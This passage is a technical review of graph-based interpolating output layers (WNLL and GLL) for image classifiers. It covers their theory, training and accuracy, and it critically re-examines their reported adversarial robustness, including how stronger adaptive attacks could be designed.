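$$0.552\,(u_1 - 1) + 0.368\,(u_1 - u_2) + 0.027\,u_1 = 0$$

Now $u_1$ is about 0.70 instead of 0.66. The correction is much larger when labels are scarce. With 10 template points among 1,000, the factor is 50.5. However, Wang and Osher ran their attacks on batches of 500 test images with a template of 500, which gives a factor of 1.5 again, so the layer was close to plain harmonic extension.

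The template must also contain every class, because a class with no template points gets a value of 0 everywhere. If the template is a random sample from $N$ equally common classes, finding them all takes $N(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N})$ draws on average, or about 29 images for ten classes and 519 for a hundred.

### The convergence theorem

A theorem supports the ratio $|X|/|X^{te}|$. Shi, Wang and Osher (2018) proved in *Error estimation of weighted nonlocal Laplacian on random point cloud* that WNLL approaches a smooth function $u$ as the points become denser. Let $M$ be the manifold, $D$ the part of it where labels are known, and $b$ the label function on $D$. Then $u$ equals $b$ on $D$ and satisfies the Laplace–Beltrami equation, $\Delta_M u = 0$, elsewhere. This equation is the averaging property for a continuous curved surface. The steady temperature of a metal sheet obeys the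 same equation when part of the sheet is held at fixed temperatures.

Let $\delta$ be the length scale of the weights, and $u_\delta$ the WNLL solution on $n$ points. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - 1/(2n)$,

$$|u_\delta - u| \le C\delta,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\delta$ or on the sample. This holds if the extra template weight $\mu$ is large enough that

$$\mu \sum_{y\in S} K_\delta(x,y) \;\ge\; C\sum_{y\in P} R_\delta(x,y)$$

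for every point $x$ in or close to $D$. Here $S$ is the template, $P$ is the whole set of points, and $K_\delta$ and $R_\delta$ are the weights for the two kinds of neighbour. The left side adds up about $|S|$ terms and the right side about $|P|$, so $\mu$ has to be of the order of $|P|/|S|$. This is where the ratio in WNLL comes from.

The theorem rests on several assumptions, and the features of a trained network may not meet them:

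- The points lie on a smooth, connected manifold without an edge. ReLU puts kinks in any surface that passes through it, and a good classifier tends to pull the classes apart, which may leave the surface in separate pieces.
- The points are spread evenly over $M$, and the template evenly over $D$. Trained features usually crowd into clusters.
- The label function is smooth on $D$, and $D$ is a region with a smooth boundary. Class labels jump from 0 to 1 wherever two classes touch. A randomly chosen template is also scattered among the test images instead of filling a region of its own, so it's not clear what $D$ would be.
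- The weights fall smoothly to exactly zero at a finite distance. Gaussian weights never reach zero, and cutting them off after 30 neighbours makes them jump.

The proof also requires the number of points, $n$, to grow like $\delta^{-(2k+6)}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold. For $k = 10$, halving the error bound would take about 67 million times as many points, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. This condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so the layer may do well with far fewer points. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the guarantee fails if the template is so sparse that some points near $D$ have no template point within range.

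A more basic limit for a defence is that the theorem takes the features as given, whereas an attacker changes them. The theorem does not bound how far a small change to the pixels can move a picture in feature space.

### Training through a second branch

Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The output of WNLL is the solution of a system of equations that involves every image in the batch, and Wang and colleagues considered its gradient too difficult to compute. They worked around the problem with a second output. After the original network they added a buffer block, which is one fully connected layer followed by ReLU. The buffer block feeds two parallel branches, an ordinary linear layer and WNLL. Training alternates between them:

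1. Train the whole network through the linear branch, using all the training images. In the later experiments of Wang and Osher, this took 400 epochs (passes through the data).
2. Split the training images at random into a template and a remainder, for example half and half.
3. Freeze everything except the buffer block. Label the remainder with WNLL, compare the results with the true labels, and update the buffer block. This took five epochs.
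4. Go through the same steps once more with a learning rate one-fifth as large.

After training, the linear branch is discarded and WNLL assigns the labels. If the template is too large to process at once, the layer runs on one part of it at a time, and a majority vote determines the final label.

The third step still needs a gradient for WNLL, and this is where the linear branch comes in. If $\hat X$ is the output of the buffer block, $\hat Y$ the WNLL prediction and $\tilde Y$ the linear one, the approximation is

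$$\frac{\partial L^{\mathrm{WNLL}}}{\partial \hat Y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat Y}{\partial \hat X} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial L^{\mathrm{Linear}}}{\partial \tilde Y}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde Y}{\partial \hat X}.$$

This is a surrogate gradient like the one in BPDA, but it is used for training. The method also replaces the value of the linear loss with that of the WNLL loss. The direction of the update still comes from the linear branch, because a gradient depends on how a loss changes, not on its value.

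The heuristic justification for the linear surrogate is that WNLL defines a harmonic function, and a linear function is the simplest harmonic function that isn't constant. This seems weak, since two harmonic functions can slope in quite different directions. In the four-point example, a straight line through the two template points has a slope of −0.33. Under the actual harmonic extension, if the point at 1 moves slightly to the right, its value falls at a rate of 0.73, so the surrogate's slope has the right sign but is less than half as steep as it should be.

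With a single feature, the surrogate gradient can be wrong only in sign or size. Real networks have many features (64 in ResNet56, a 56-layer residual network), so the surrogate can point in a wrong direction altogether. The linear branch also has no access to the positions of individual template points, which largely determine what WNLL predicts.

Still, the approximation was good enough for training. Test accuracy jumped when the network switched from the linear branch to WNLL at epoch 400. Some of that jump must come from the change of classifier, because the new output labels the same features differently before any further training. Wang and Osher also used the surrogate to attack the finished network. A poor gradient weakens such an attack, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

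### Accuracy on unaltered images, and its price

WNLL has some advantage even without a deep network. Wang and Osher applied it directly to the pixels and compared it with a softmax classifier. On handwritten digits, WNLL was 97.74% accurate and softmax 92.65%. On photographs of house numbers, WNLL was 56.17% accurate and softmax 24.66%. The difference was small on CIFAR-10, where WNLL reached 40.73% and softmax 39.91%.

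They then trained 15 deep networks with each output. These are some of the CIFAR-10 error rates, each the median of five runs:

| Network | Softmax, 50,000 images | WNLL, 50,000 images | Softmax, 1,000 images | WNLL, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 6.72% | 5.69% | 25.41% | 22.23% |
| ResNet20 | 9.06% | 7.09% | 34.90% | 29.91% |
| ResNet56 | 7.24% | 5.61% | 37.83% | 28.18% |
| ResNet110 | 6.41% | 4.98% | 42.94% | 28.29% |

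With all the training data, WNLL cut errors by between a fifth and a third in most of the residual networks, and by somewhat less in VGG, an older design. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, ResNet56's error fell from 30.03% to 25.36%. The differences were most striking with small training sets. With 1,000 images, the deepest softmax networks did worse than the shallower ones, probably because they overfitted, whereas the WNLL error levelled off at around 28%.

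The comparison was reasonably careful. The softmax networks trained for 810 epochs, the same total as the WNLL networks. WNLL needs batches of 2,000 images, but batches of that size made the softmax networks worse, so batch size doesn't explain the gain. Replacing softmax with a support vector machine instead raised the error of ResNet56 to 8.58%.

The layer's main drawback is its speed, because it has to find nearest neighbours and solve the linear systems for every batch. In *Adversarial Defense via the Data-Dependent Activation, Total Variation Minimization, and Adversarial Training*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured the effect for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. Test time rose from 0.66 to 14.09 seconds, about 21 times as long. Training time rose from 3,926 to 7,378 seconds, and memory use from 1,007 to 1,563 megabytes. A larger template requires more computation,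 but they found that its size made little difference to performance above 1,000 images.

### An exact gradient

Brown, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *GLL* that the gradient is not as hard to compute as it had seemed. Their graph learning layer (GLL) also builds a similarity graph and extends labels over it from the template (which they call the base set), but it needs no linear branch. Their main experiments use plain harmonic extension, without WNLL's extra weight.

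The difficulty is that a change to any one weight in the graph changes every unknown value. Computing each effect separately would mean solving a new linear system for every weight. The adjoint method obtains all of them from one additional system. Let $J$ be the loss. Backpropagation first provides $\partial J/\partial u(x)$, the effect of each output on the loss. The layer then solves for a second function $v$:

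$$\sum_y w(x,y)\,\big(v(x)-v(y)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial u(x)} \ \text{ for unlabelled } x, \qquad v(x) = 0 \ \text{ for template points.}$$

This is the equation for $u$ again, except that the template values are now zero and the loss gradient stands on the right. Once $v$ is known, the effect of the weight between any two points is simply

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w(x,y)} = -\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)\big(v(x)-v(y)\big).$$

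One system is enough because differentiating the equation for $u$ with respect to any weight gives a linear system for the change in $u$ with the same symmetric matrix. Only the right-hand side depends on the weight. Because the matrix is symmetric, we can apply its inverse once to the loss gradient instead of to each right-hand side in turn. The result is $v$, which we can use for every weight.

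The four-point line shows the whole calculation. To find how $u_1$ changes as its point moves, set $J = u_1$. The two equations for $v$ are

$$0.754\,v_1 - 0.368\,v_2 = 1, \qquad -0.368\,v_1 + 0.754\,v_2 = 0,$$

with the solution $v_1 = 1.74$ and $v_2 = 0.85$. The formula then gives the effect on $u_1$ of each weight that involves the moving point: 0.599 for its link to the point at 0, −0.278 for the link to the point at 2, and −1.141 for the link to the point at 3. As the point moves to the right, these three weights change at rates of −0.736, 0.736 and 0.073. Multiplying and adding gives

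$$-0.441 - 0.204 - 0.084 = -0.729,$$

which is the slope that the linear surrogate put at −0.33.

In a real network, the last step is to go from the weights back to the features. GLL uses

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{-4\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\varepsilon_i\,\varepsilon_j}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Moving one point can therefore change the scale of many weights, and Brown and colleagues include this effect in the gradient. They do treat the list of neighbours as fixed. That is correct for small movements unless two points are tied for $k$-th place, in which case a link can appear or vanish abruptly. The weight of such a link is about 0.02 when the two scales are similar, so the gradient is exact between small jumps. The layer only needs gradients for pairs of points that are linked, which keeps the computation manageable.

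Their theorem covers a broad family of equations on graphs, including those that give some neighbours more weight than others, so the same method should work for WNLL. An attacker could then use the WNLL network's actual gradient instead of the one from the linear branch.

### What GLL adds to natural accuracy

With a usable gradient, the whole network can train through the graph layer. Each CIFAR-10 batch had 1,500 images, of which 250 formed the base set, and the loss was calculated only on the other 1,250. Brown and colleagues drew a new base set every epoch. An untrained network's features have little relation to the classes, so the graph is of little use at first. They therefore began with contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to place altered copies of the same image close together and different images further apart.

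They gave the same pretraining to networks with WNLL and to networks with a softmax output preceded by two fully connected layers. These are the average error rates for ResNet56. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes.

| Training data | Softmax | WNLL | GLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 7.69% | 6.17% | 5.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 32.28% | 30.22% | 30.37% |
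| EMNIST, 112,800 images | 9.98% | 10.80% | 9.90% |
| EMNIST, 2,256 images | 15.74% | 17.81% | 14.61% |

Across nine networks and three amounts of training data, GLL had the lowest average error in 24 of 27 comparisons on CIFAR-10. On EMNIST, GLL was roughly level with softmax when there was plenty of data. With 2% of the data, it was better on all nine networks, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. WNLL did worse than softmax in all 27 EMNIST comparisons, so its advantage does not carry over to all datasets.

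Much of the earlier small-data gain probably came from a weak softmax baseline that better training can fix. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and Osher had measured a gap of almost 15 points between the error rates of softmax and WNLL on ResNet110 (42.94% against 28.29%). In the newer experiments the gap was two points (31.67% against 29.67%), because softmax had improved by 11 points while WNLL had hardly changed. The two experiments chose their 1,000 images differently and differed in other training details, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

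One of the GLL experiments has a similar problem. On small pictures of clothing, a deliberately oversized network had an error of 45.42% with a softmax output and 8.90% with GLL. But applying GLL to the features of the softmax-trained network, without further training, reduced the error to 14.66%. Those features were evidently already fairly good, and most of the difference came from a softmax output that had failed to train.

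It is also hard to tell how much of GLL's lead over WNLL comes from the exact gradient, because their training differs in other ways. WNLL freezes most of the network during its graph stage, which lasts only five epochs for every 400 with the linear branch, whereas GLL always trains the whole network through the graph. An experiment that changed only the gradient would show how much it contributes.

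GLL is still slower than softmax, though the gap depends on the network. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, a batch of 128 images took about ten times as long as with softmax. With ResNet-18 and batches of 1,024, each batch took only 1.5 times as long, because the time needed to solve the graph equations doesn't grow with the size of the network that produces the features.

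## How much robustness have interpolating output layers shown?

In ordinary networks, WNLL's protection disappears once the attacker takes several small steps instead of one large one. In adversarially trained networks, WNLL raised the measured robust accuracy by between 7 and 23 percentage points, but those attacks did not use the interpolating layer's gradient. GLL has such a gradient and did well even without adversarial training. However, one experiment suggests that its gradient is a poor guide for an attacker, which would make the layer look more robust than it is.

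### Networks trained on unaltered images

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization*, trained ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 with each output and attacked both networks. The 2020 version of the paper has very different results for the same kind of experiment. These are the robust accuracies at an $\epsilon$ of 0.02, or about 5/255:

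| Attack | Softmax, 2018 | WNLL, 2018 | Softmax, 2020 | WNLL, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 60.4% | 71.1% | 36.9% | 58.5% |
| IFGSM (ten steps) | 20.6% | 43.7% | 0% | 0.49% |

The 2018 attacks were evidently too weak. An ordinary ResNet56 should have almost no resistance to ten-step IFGSM, yet it still classified a fifth of the images correctly. Raising $\epsilon$ fivefold to 0.1 reduced accuracy under FGSM only from 60.4% to 53.5% with softmax and from 71.1% to 67.3% with WNLL. The 2018 formula for IFGSM uses steps of size $\epsilon$ and never clips the total change. If the code followed the formula, ten steps at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 could have turned any image into any other. WNLL's accuracy was still 27.0%, far higher than it would have been under an effective attack with that much freedom.

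The 2020 figures largely undermine the original claim. WNLL clearly performs better under FGSM, but a ten-step attack within the same perturbation limit made the network misclassify all but about one image in 200.

The 2020 version takes this success as evidence that the surrogate gradient from the linear branch is good enough for attacks, but ordinary networks are too easy to fool for that to follow. Adversarial images computed with IFGSM on the softmax network, without any knowledge of the WNLL network, reduced the WNLL network's accuracy to 3.37%. Any roughly correct direction seems to work against such a network, so a more robust network would be a harder test of the gradient.

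### Total variation minimisation

The headline figures in both versions came from a combination of defences. Besides WNLL, Wang and colleagues used total variation minimisation, which simplifies a picture before the network classifies it. It drops a random set of pixels and looks for a smooth picture $z$ that agrees with the remaining pixels of the input $x$:

$$\min_z \; \|(1-M)\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

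Here $M$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother picture. Smoothing removes part of the adversarial change, along with real detail. The training data also included smoothed pictures, so that the network could learn to recognise them.

In 2018 they reported that the full combination improved accuracy under the strongest attacks by up to 20.6 points for FGSM, 50.7 for IFGSM and 68.7 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. By 2020 the gain under IFGSM had shrunk to 38.9 points. The detailed 2020 results show how little of this came from the output layer. These are the accuracies on smoothed IFGSM images at an $\epsilon$ of 0.02:

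| Training data | Softmax | WNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| Smoothed pictures | 43.4% | 37.3% |
| Both | 38.4% | 38.5% |

A softmax network trained only on smoothed pictures achieved the best result. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best softmax combination reached 54.0% and the best WNLL one 54.5%. WNLL kept a lead of about four points only under FGSM (55.4% against 51.1%, with both kinds of training data).

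Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of smoothing. The attacker computed each adversarial image on the network alone, without accounting for the smoothing that the defender applied afterwards. An adaptive attacker could account for it by using BPDA and averaging over several random masks. The 2020 version acknowledges that attackers had already broken defences based on transforming the image, so it turns to adversarial training.

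### WNLL with adversarial training

The most striking claim in the 2020 version is that replacing softmax with WNLL raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet20 under IFGSM from about 46% to about 69%. The attack used a step size of 8/255, equal to the highest $\epsilon$ in the experiment.

Such large steps make IFGSM very coarse. The first step moves every pixel value up or down by 8/255, the maximum allowed. The second either leaves it there or returns it to its starting value, so each value has only three possible positions. With steps of 1/255, it would have 17.

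It's also unclear whether $\epsilon$ limited the total perturbation. The gap between the two outputs was about 23 points at every $\epsilon$ from 1/255 to 8/255. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network normally loses only a few points, which leaves little room for a gap of 23. Accuracy at this $\epsilon$ also kept falling as the number of steps grew, although the first step already reaches the limit. Both results would make more sense if the steps had added up without the total being clipped to $\epsilon$, and the training algorithm as printed has no clipping step.

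Wang and Osher ran a more conventional test in 2019. They trained for 120 epochs with ten-step PGD, using a random start, a step size of 2/255 and an $\epsilon$ of 8/255. They then attacked the trained models with 20 or 100 steps of 1/255, keeping the same $\epsilon$. The last column of this table shows a transfer attack, in which the adversarial images came from the softmax version of the same architecture.

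| Network | Softmax, IFGSM with 20 steps | WNLL, IFGSM with 20 steps | WNLL, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 46.03% | 53.31% | 53.44% |
| ResNet56 | 50.98% | 58.19% | 57.94% |
| WideResNet34 | 48.93% | 63.03% | 67.07% |

For ResNet20, the softmax figure is the same as before, but the gain from WNLL is 7 points instead of 23. Using 100 steps lowered the accuracies by less than one point. Accuracy on unaltered images was 0.2 to 0.9 points higher with WNLL in all three networks.

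The gain of 14 points for WideResNet34 is partly due to a weak baseline. With softmax, this network was less robust than the much smaller ResNet56. Wang and Osher also compared their 63.03% with the 56.61% that other researchers had reported for TRADES, a refined form of adversarial training, which gives a lead of about six points. On handwritten digits, where the softmax network was already very robust, WNLL raised accuracy under 100 steps of IFGSM from 96.09% to 96.90%.

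Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, WNLL was ahead by 5 to 13 points on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 64% and 72%. But this attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so given enough time it should succeed on practically every image, even against a robust network. Wang and Osher stopped it after 50 iterations and used one fixed weight $c$ instead of searching for the best one. Their figures therefore mostly show how often a short search succeeds.

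### Which classifier did the attack target?

Although WNLL assigns the final labels, the attacks of Wang and Osher get their gradient from the linear branch. Let $h$ be the features of a picture and $w_k$ the linear branch's weight vector for class $k$. The gradient of the linear branch's cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

$$\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The attack then follows this gradient back through the network to the pixels. Neither the template nor the similarity graph appears anywhere in it.

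Wang and Osher set the linear loss to the value of the WNLL loss but, as in training, this doesn't change the direction of the gradient. Read literally, the formula describes an attack on the linear classifier, and WNLL then labels the resulting adversarial images.

The formula could also mean something closer to BPDA, in which WNLL's outputs $u_k$ take the place of $p_k$ while the weights $w_k$ stay. That would be a better attack, but not by much. With two classes it makes no difference, because the sum is then

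$$(1-p_c)\,(w_{\text{other}} - w_c),$$

and replacing $p_c$ changes only its size. With ten classes, the attack can concentrate on the wrong class that WNLL finds most likely. It still moves towards that class in the direction the linear branch prefers.

That direction can be a bad one for the attacker. Suppose that each picture has two features and that the template holds a frog at (0, 0) and trucks at (0, 1) and (3, 0). The linear branch separates the classes by the first feature alone and misclassifies the truck at (0, 1). The attacker starts from a frog picture at (0, 0.4). With $\sigma = 1$ and no other unlabelled pictures, moving it up by 0.1 is enough to make WNLL label it a truck. But the linear branch's gradient points to the right, and in that direction the attacker has to move the picture by 1.2, twelve times as far. If the pixel limit lets the picture move only 0.5 in feature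 space, the attack fails although an adversarial example is 0.1 away.

I constructed this example to be extreme, and real features may be kinder to the surrogate.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's formula uses logits, which WNLL does not have. If the logits came from the linear branch, this attack also targeted the linear classifier.

### What the transfer tests show

Wang and Osher used transfer attacks as a second check and concluded that they were less effective than white-box attacks, but most of the differences are surprisingly small. ResNet20's accuracy was only 0.13 points higher under the transfer attack than under the white-box attack. ResNet56's accuracy was slightly lower under the transfer attack (57.94% against 58.19%), as it was when the attack was FGSM (60.00% against 60.50%). Only WideResNet34 showed a clear difference, of four points.

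A white-box attack should lower accuracy much more than a transfer attack, which is computed on a different network. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a white-box attack lowered accuracy 14 points further than a transfer attack from an independently trained copy. If a white-box attack on the WNLL network does no better than a transfer attack, it is probably making little use of its full access to the network.

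The comparison also suggests that the gain could be an ordinary transfer loss, with no added robustness. Adversarial images lose some of their effect when they move from one classifier to another. The softmax ResNet20 kept 46.03% accuracy on images made for it, and the WNLL network kept 53.44% on images from the same attack. This seven-point difference is smaller than the 14 points that Mądry and colleagues found without changing the output function. To help settle this, one could measure the accuracy of a second softmax network on the transferred images, and the accuracy of the linear branch on the images that supposedly attack WNLL.

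The earlier experiments on ordinary networks had the same problem. In the 2018 results, FGSM images made for the softmax network lowered WNLL's accuracy to 65.4% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.02, while a direct attack lowered it only to 71.1%. In the 2020 results, transferred FGSM images were also more effective than direct ones at an $\epsilon$ of 0.04 and above.

### Pictures that affect each other's labels

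Because WNLL and GLL label a whole batch together, the other unlabelled pictures in it can be enough to change a picture's label.

If a frog template is at 0 on a line, a truck template at 3 and an unlabelled picture at 1, plain harmonic extension with $\sigma = 1$ gives the picture a frog value of 0.95. Adding three unlabelled pictures at 2 lowers that value to 0.41, because they are close to the truck template and so have low frog values themselves. The first picture's label changes to truck even though its pixels are unchanged. With WNLL's extra template weight, changing the label takes four added pictures instead of three.

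An attacker who controls several pictures in a batch could use this to change the label of somebody else's picture. The usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't cover such an attack, because it allows changes only to the picture under attack. The effect can also work against an attacker, because a picture that fools the network in one batch may get the right label in a batch with different pictures.

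Wang and Osher found that batch size made little difference to their attacks. But their surrogate gradient treats each image separately, so it could not have exploited the links between images in a batch. A joint attack on the whole batch might still do better.

### GLL's robustness tests

Brown and colleagues compared GLL with softmax and WNLL, using a small convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-18 for small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant, for CIFAR-10. They trained each network once on unaltered images and once on images perturbed by five-step PGD, without the contrastive pretraining they used in their other experiments. They attacked GLL with its exact gradient and WNLL with the gradient of a linear layer.

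The table gives robust accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates. The nominal $\epsilon$ for IFGSM is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and training | Softmax, IFGSM | WNLL, IFGSM | GLL, IFGSM | Softmax, C&W | WNLL, C&W | GLL, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 91.5% | 95.4% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 93.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
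| FashionMNIST, ordinary | 18.3% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 25.4% | 57.2% |
| FashionMNIST, adversarial | 85.7% | 88.7% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.2% | 7.7% | 54.4% | 53.0% | 6.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 71.0% | 71.6% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 49.7% | 78.1% |

GLL did best in most comparisons, and its natural accuracy was never much more than one percentage point below that of softmax. Under FGSM, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were 80.5% accurate with GLL, 74.8% with WNLL and 74.0% with softmax. Without adversarial training, accuracy under FGSM was 59.1% with GLL, 41.8% with WNLL and 50.8% with softmax.

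WNLL's earlier gain did not carry over to the new set-up in the GLL paper. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, WNLL was only 0.6 points ahead of softmax under IFGSM, compared with 7 to 14 points in the 2019 experiments. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was 26 points behind. The networks and attack settings were different, so this isn't an exact replication. It also isn't fully independent, because Andrea Bertozzi is an author of both the 2018 WNLL paper and the GLL paper.

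The absolute figures need some care because the perturbations were probably smaller than their nominal size. On MNIST, the ordinary softmax network kept 91.5% accuracy under IFGSM at a nominal $\epsilon$ of 0.3, while the ordinary networks that Nayebi and Ganguli attacked kept less than 6% under FGSM, a weaker attack, at 0.25. Brown and colleagues rescaled the images to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If $\epsilon$ applies to the rescaled values, then 0.3 on MNIST is about 0.09 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 is about 3/255. That would also explain how a fairly small softmax network reached 71% on CIFAR-10, close to the best RobustBench results at 8/255.

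The attacks were also short. IFGSM took steps of 0.05, and the number of steps was five times $\epsilon$ divided by the step size. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST it therefore took five steps, each as large as the limit, so every pixel value again had only three possible positions. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 50 or 100 iterations and, because GLL has no logits, used probabilities, which can give an attacker less guidance. It clearly stopped too early, because it left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 77.2% accuracy, well above the 54.4% under IFGSM, even though it had no limit on the size of the perturbation.

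### When the exact gradient is the weaker one

Using GLL's exact gradient may not give the strictest possible test, because that gradient can vanish. Every term in it contains a difference $u(x)-u(y)$ between the values of two linked points.

If a frog picture lies in a cluster with no links to the rest of the graph, and every template picture in the cluster is a frog, then every point in the cluster has a frog value of exactly 1. The difference $u(x)-u(y)$ is then zero for every pair, so the gradient is zero whatever the loss and gives the attacker no direction. If the links to other classes are very weak, the gradient is tiny, and numerical errors in solving the equations may determine its sign. Even so, a small change to the pixels might move the picture into a cluster of trucks.

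Brown and colleagues expect training with GLL to produce features whose graph is nearly disjoint by class. They note that a totally disjoint graph can prevent learning. Such a graph would also stop a gradient-based attack, for the same reason.

One of their experiments offers some evidence for this. They trained a network on MNIST with a softmax output and replaced softmax with GLL for testing. They then attacked this combination with FGSM twice, once using GLL's gradient and once using the gradient of the original softmax classifier. GLL assigned the final labels both times. The network was much more robust to the attack that used GLL's gradient.

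Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that GLL is harder to attack. But both runs used the same network, test images and final classifier, so the same adversarial examples existed in both. Only the attacker's gradient differed, and a white-box attacker can choose the better one. The lower accuracy is therefore the relevant figure, and the higher one shows that the attack using GLL's gradient missed some adversarial examples. The experiment covers only a one-step attack on a network trained with softmax, so we can't use it to estimate how much the CIFAR-10 results would change.

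Brown and colleagues compare GLL with WNLL and conclude that exact gradients make a network more robust than approximate ones. However, they attacked WNLL with linear gradients and GLL with exact ones, so WNLL may have done worse partly because it faced the more effective attack.

The Carlini-Wagner results fit the same explanation. The attack moved images less far when the network used GLL, which Brown and colleagues interpret as resistance, but an attack with hardly any gradient to follow would also barely move the images. In a further experiment on MNIST, Brown and colleagues raised $c$, the weight on causing a mistake, from the usual 20 to as much as $10^9$, and GLL remained ahead. We would expect the attack to need such large weights if the gradient of that term were close to zero, though this isn't proof.

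### What an adaptive attack would need

Researchers who proposed one of the two layers ran all of these tests. A convincing attack would have to deal with the weaknesses of both gradients, and most of the tools for it already exist.

The attacker could start with the exact gradient, which the adjoint method should now provide for WNLL too. To keep the gradient from vanishing, they could soften the graph on the backward pass, using a larger $\sigma$ and more neighbours so that each image stays linked to template points of other classes. The real layer would still assign the labels on the forward pass. They could then try training a linear classifier on the trained network's features and using its gradient instead. This takes little compute and seems to work well against GLL.

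A third option avoids the output layer altogether. The attacker picks a template picture $t$ from a wrong class and makes the features of the attacked picture resemble those of $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|h(x') - h(t)\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network that computes the features. Since WNLL and GLL classify images by their distances in feature space, an image whose features are close enough to those of several trucks will be labelled a truck. This loss has a useful gradient even when $u$ is constant throughout a cluster. The attacker should try many targets, because some will be much easier to reach than others.

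Evaluators should attack one image at a time while keeping the other images in the batch fixed and unaltered, and should evaluate joint attacks separately. If the defender draws a new template each time, the attacker should average over several templates. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails, including a decision-based attack that needs no gradient.

Attacks on a related defence suggest that this approach can work. A deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier compares an image's features with those of stored training images and takes a vote among the closest. The vote changes only when an image enters or leaves that group, so it has no useful gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the sharp cut-off between neighbours and non-neighbours with a smooth function of distance. This let them use gradient descent to move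 an image's features towards stored examples of a wrong class, and their attack was considerably more effective than earlier ones. WNLL and GLL spread labels across a graph instead of counting votes, but they depend on the same distances to stored examples, so the attack should need only small changes.

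## Does the geometry of feature space explain the reported gains?

The paper that proposed WNLL attributes its robustness to the shape of the data in feature space, but a few plots and two example images are too little evidence for that explanation. In an ordinary network, an attacker can move an image's features so far that the choice of output function hardly matters. Adversarial training limits that movement, so the output function might make a difference in adversarially trained networks.

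### The case for a curved boundary

The softmax boundary between two classes is flat because the logits are linear in the features, whereas Wang and Osher assume that the features lie on a curved surface. If the features of frog images form a curved band, a flat boundary may have to pass close to part of it, and an attacker can easily push the features there across the boundary. WNLL's boundary can bend around the band.

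Suppose softmax puts its flat boundary at 1 along some feature, with frogs below and trucks above, because this suits most images. In one region, the nearest frog in the template is at 0.9 and the nearest truck is at 2.5. An attack moves a frog picture from 0.8 to 1.2, so softmax now labels it a truck. With $\sigma = 1$, WNLL gives the frog a weight of 0.91 and the truck a weight of 0.18, and interpolating between them gives a frog value of 0.83. WNLL still labels the picture correctly because it remains closer to the frog than to the truck.

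A network learns its features together with its output function, which weakens the geometric explanation. The layers before softmax are nonlinear, and training adjusts them until a flat boundary can separate the classes. When Wang and colleagues plotted softmax features of unaltered images, a straight line separated the two classes very well.

### Two classes in two dimensions

Both papers plot features from the airplane and automobile classes of CIFAR-10, using 1,000 training images and 100 test images of each. To plot ResNet56's 64 features in two dimensions, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and kept the top two. They also trained a softmax network with an extra layer that reduced the features to two numbers. Adding this layer hardly changed the network's accuracy.

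On unaltered images, the WNLL features looked better separated than the softmax features, but neither paper quantifies the separation. The researchers then attacked the test images with a single gradient step, which mixed the two classes under both output functions in Wang and Osher's plots. If the step size was 1/255, as in their other CIFAR-10 attacks, each pixel value moved by only an eighth of the usual limit.

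For their plots, Wang and colleagues attacked the images using FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.02. The two classes moved towards each other in both the softmax and WNLL networks, but WNLL interpolation still labelled the attacked images more accurately than softmax did. A ten-step attack with the same $\epsilon$ removed almost all of that advantage, so the plots show the kind of attack that WNLL resisted best.

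Two dimensions out of 64 are also a poor basis for judging separation. Classes that overlap in the plot may be well separated in the other 62 dimensions. Principal component analysis leaves out the directions in which the data vary least, and an attacker may be using those.

Wang and Osher also picked one attacked digit and one attacked CIFAR-10 image at random and found the five unaltered training images with the most similar features to each. All five of the digit's neighbours had the right class, as did the three closest to the CIFAR-10 image. They concluded that such neighbours lead WNLL to the correct label.

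It isn't clear which network these images were meant to fool. The text says a softmax network misclassified them, while the caption describes attacks on WNLL networks. If the text is right, the examples may only show that an attack made for one network failed on another. If the caption is right, they are two images on which the attack failed.

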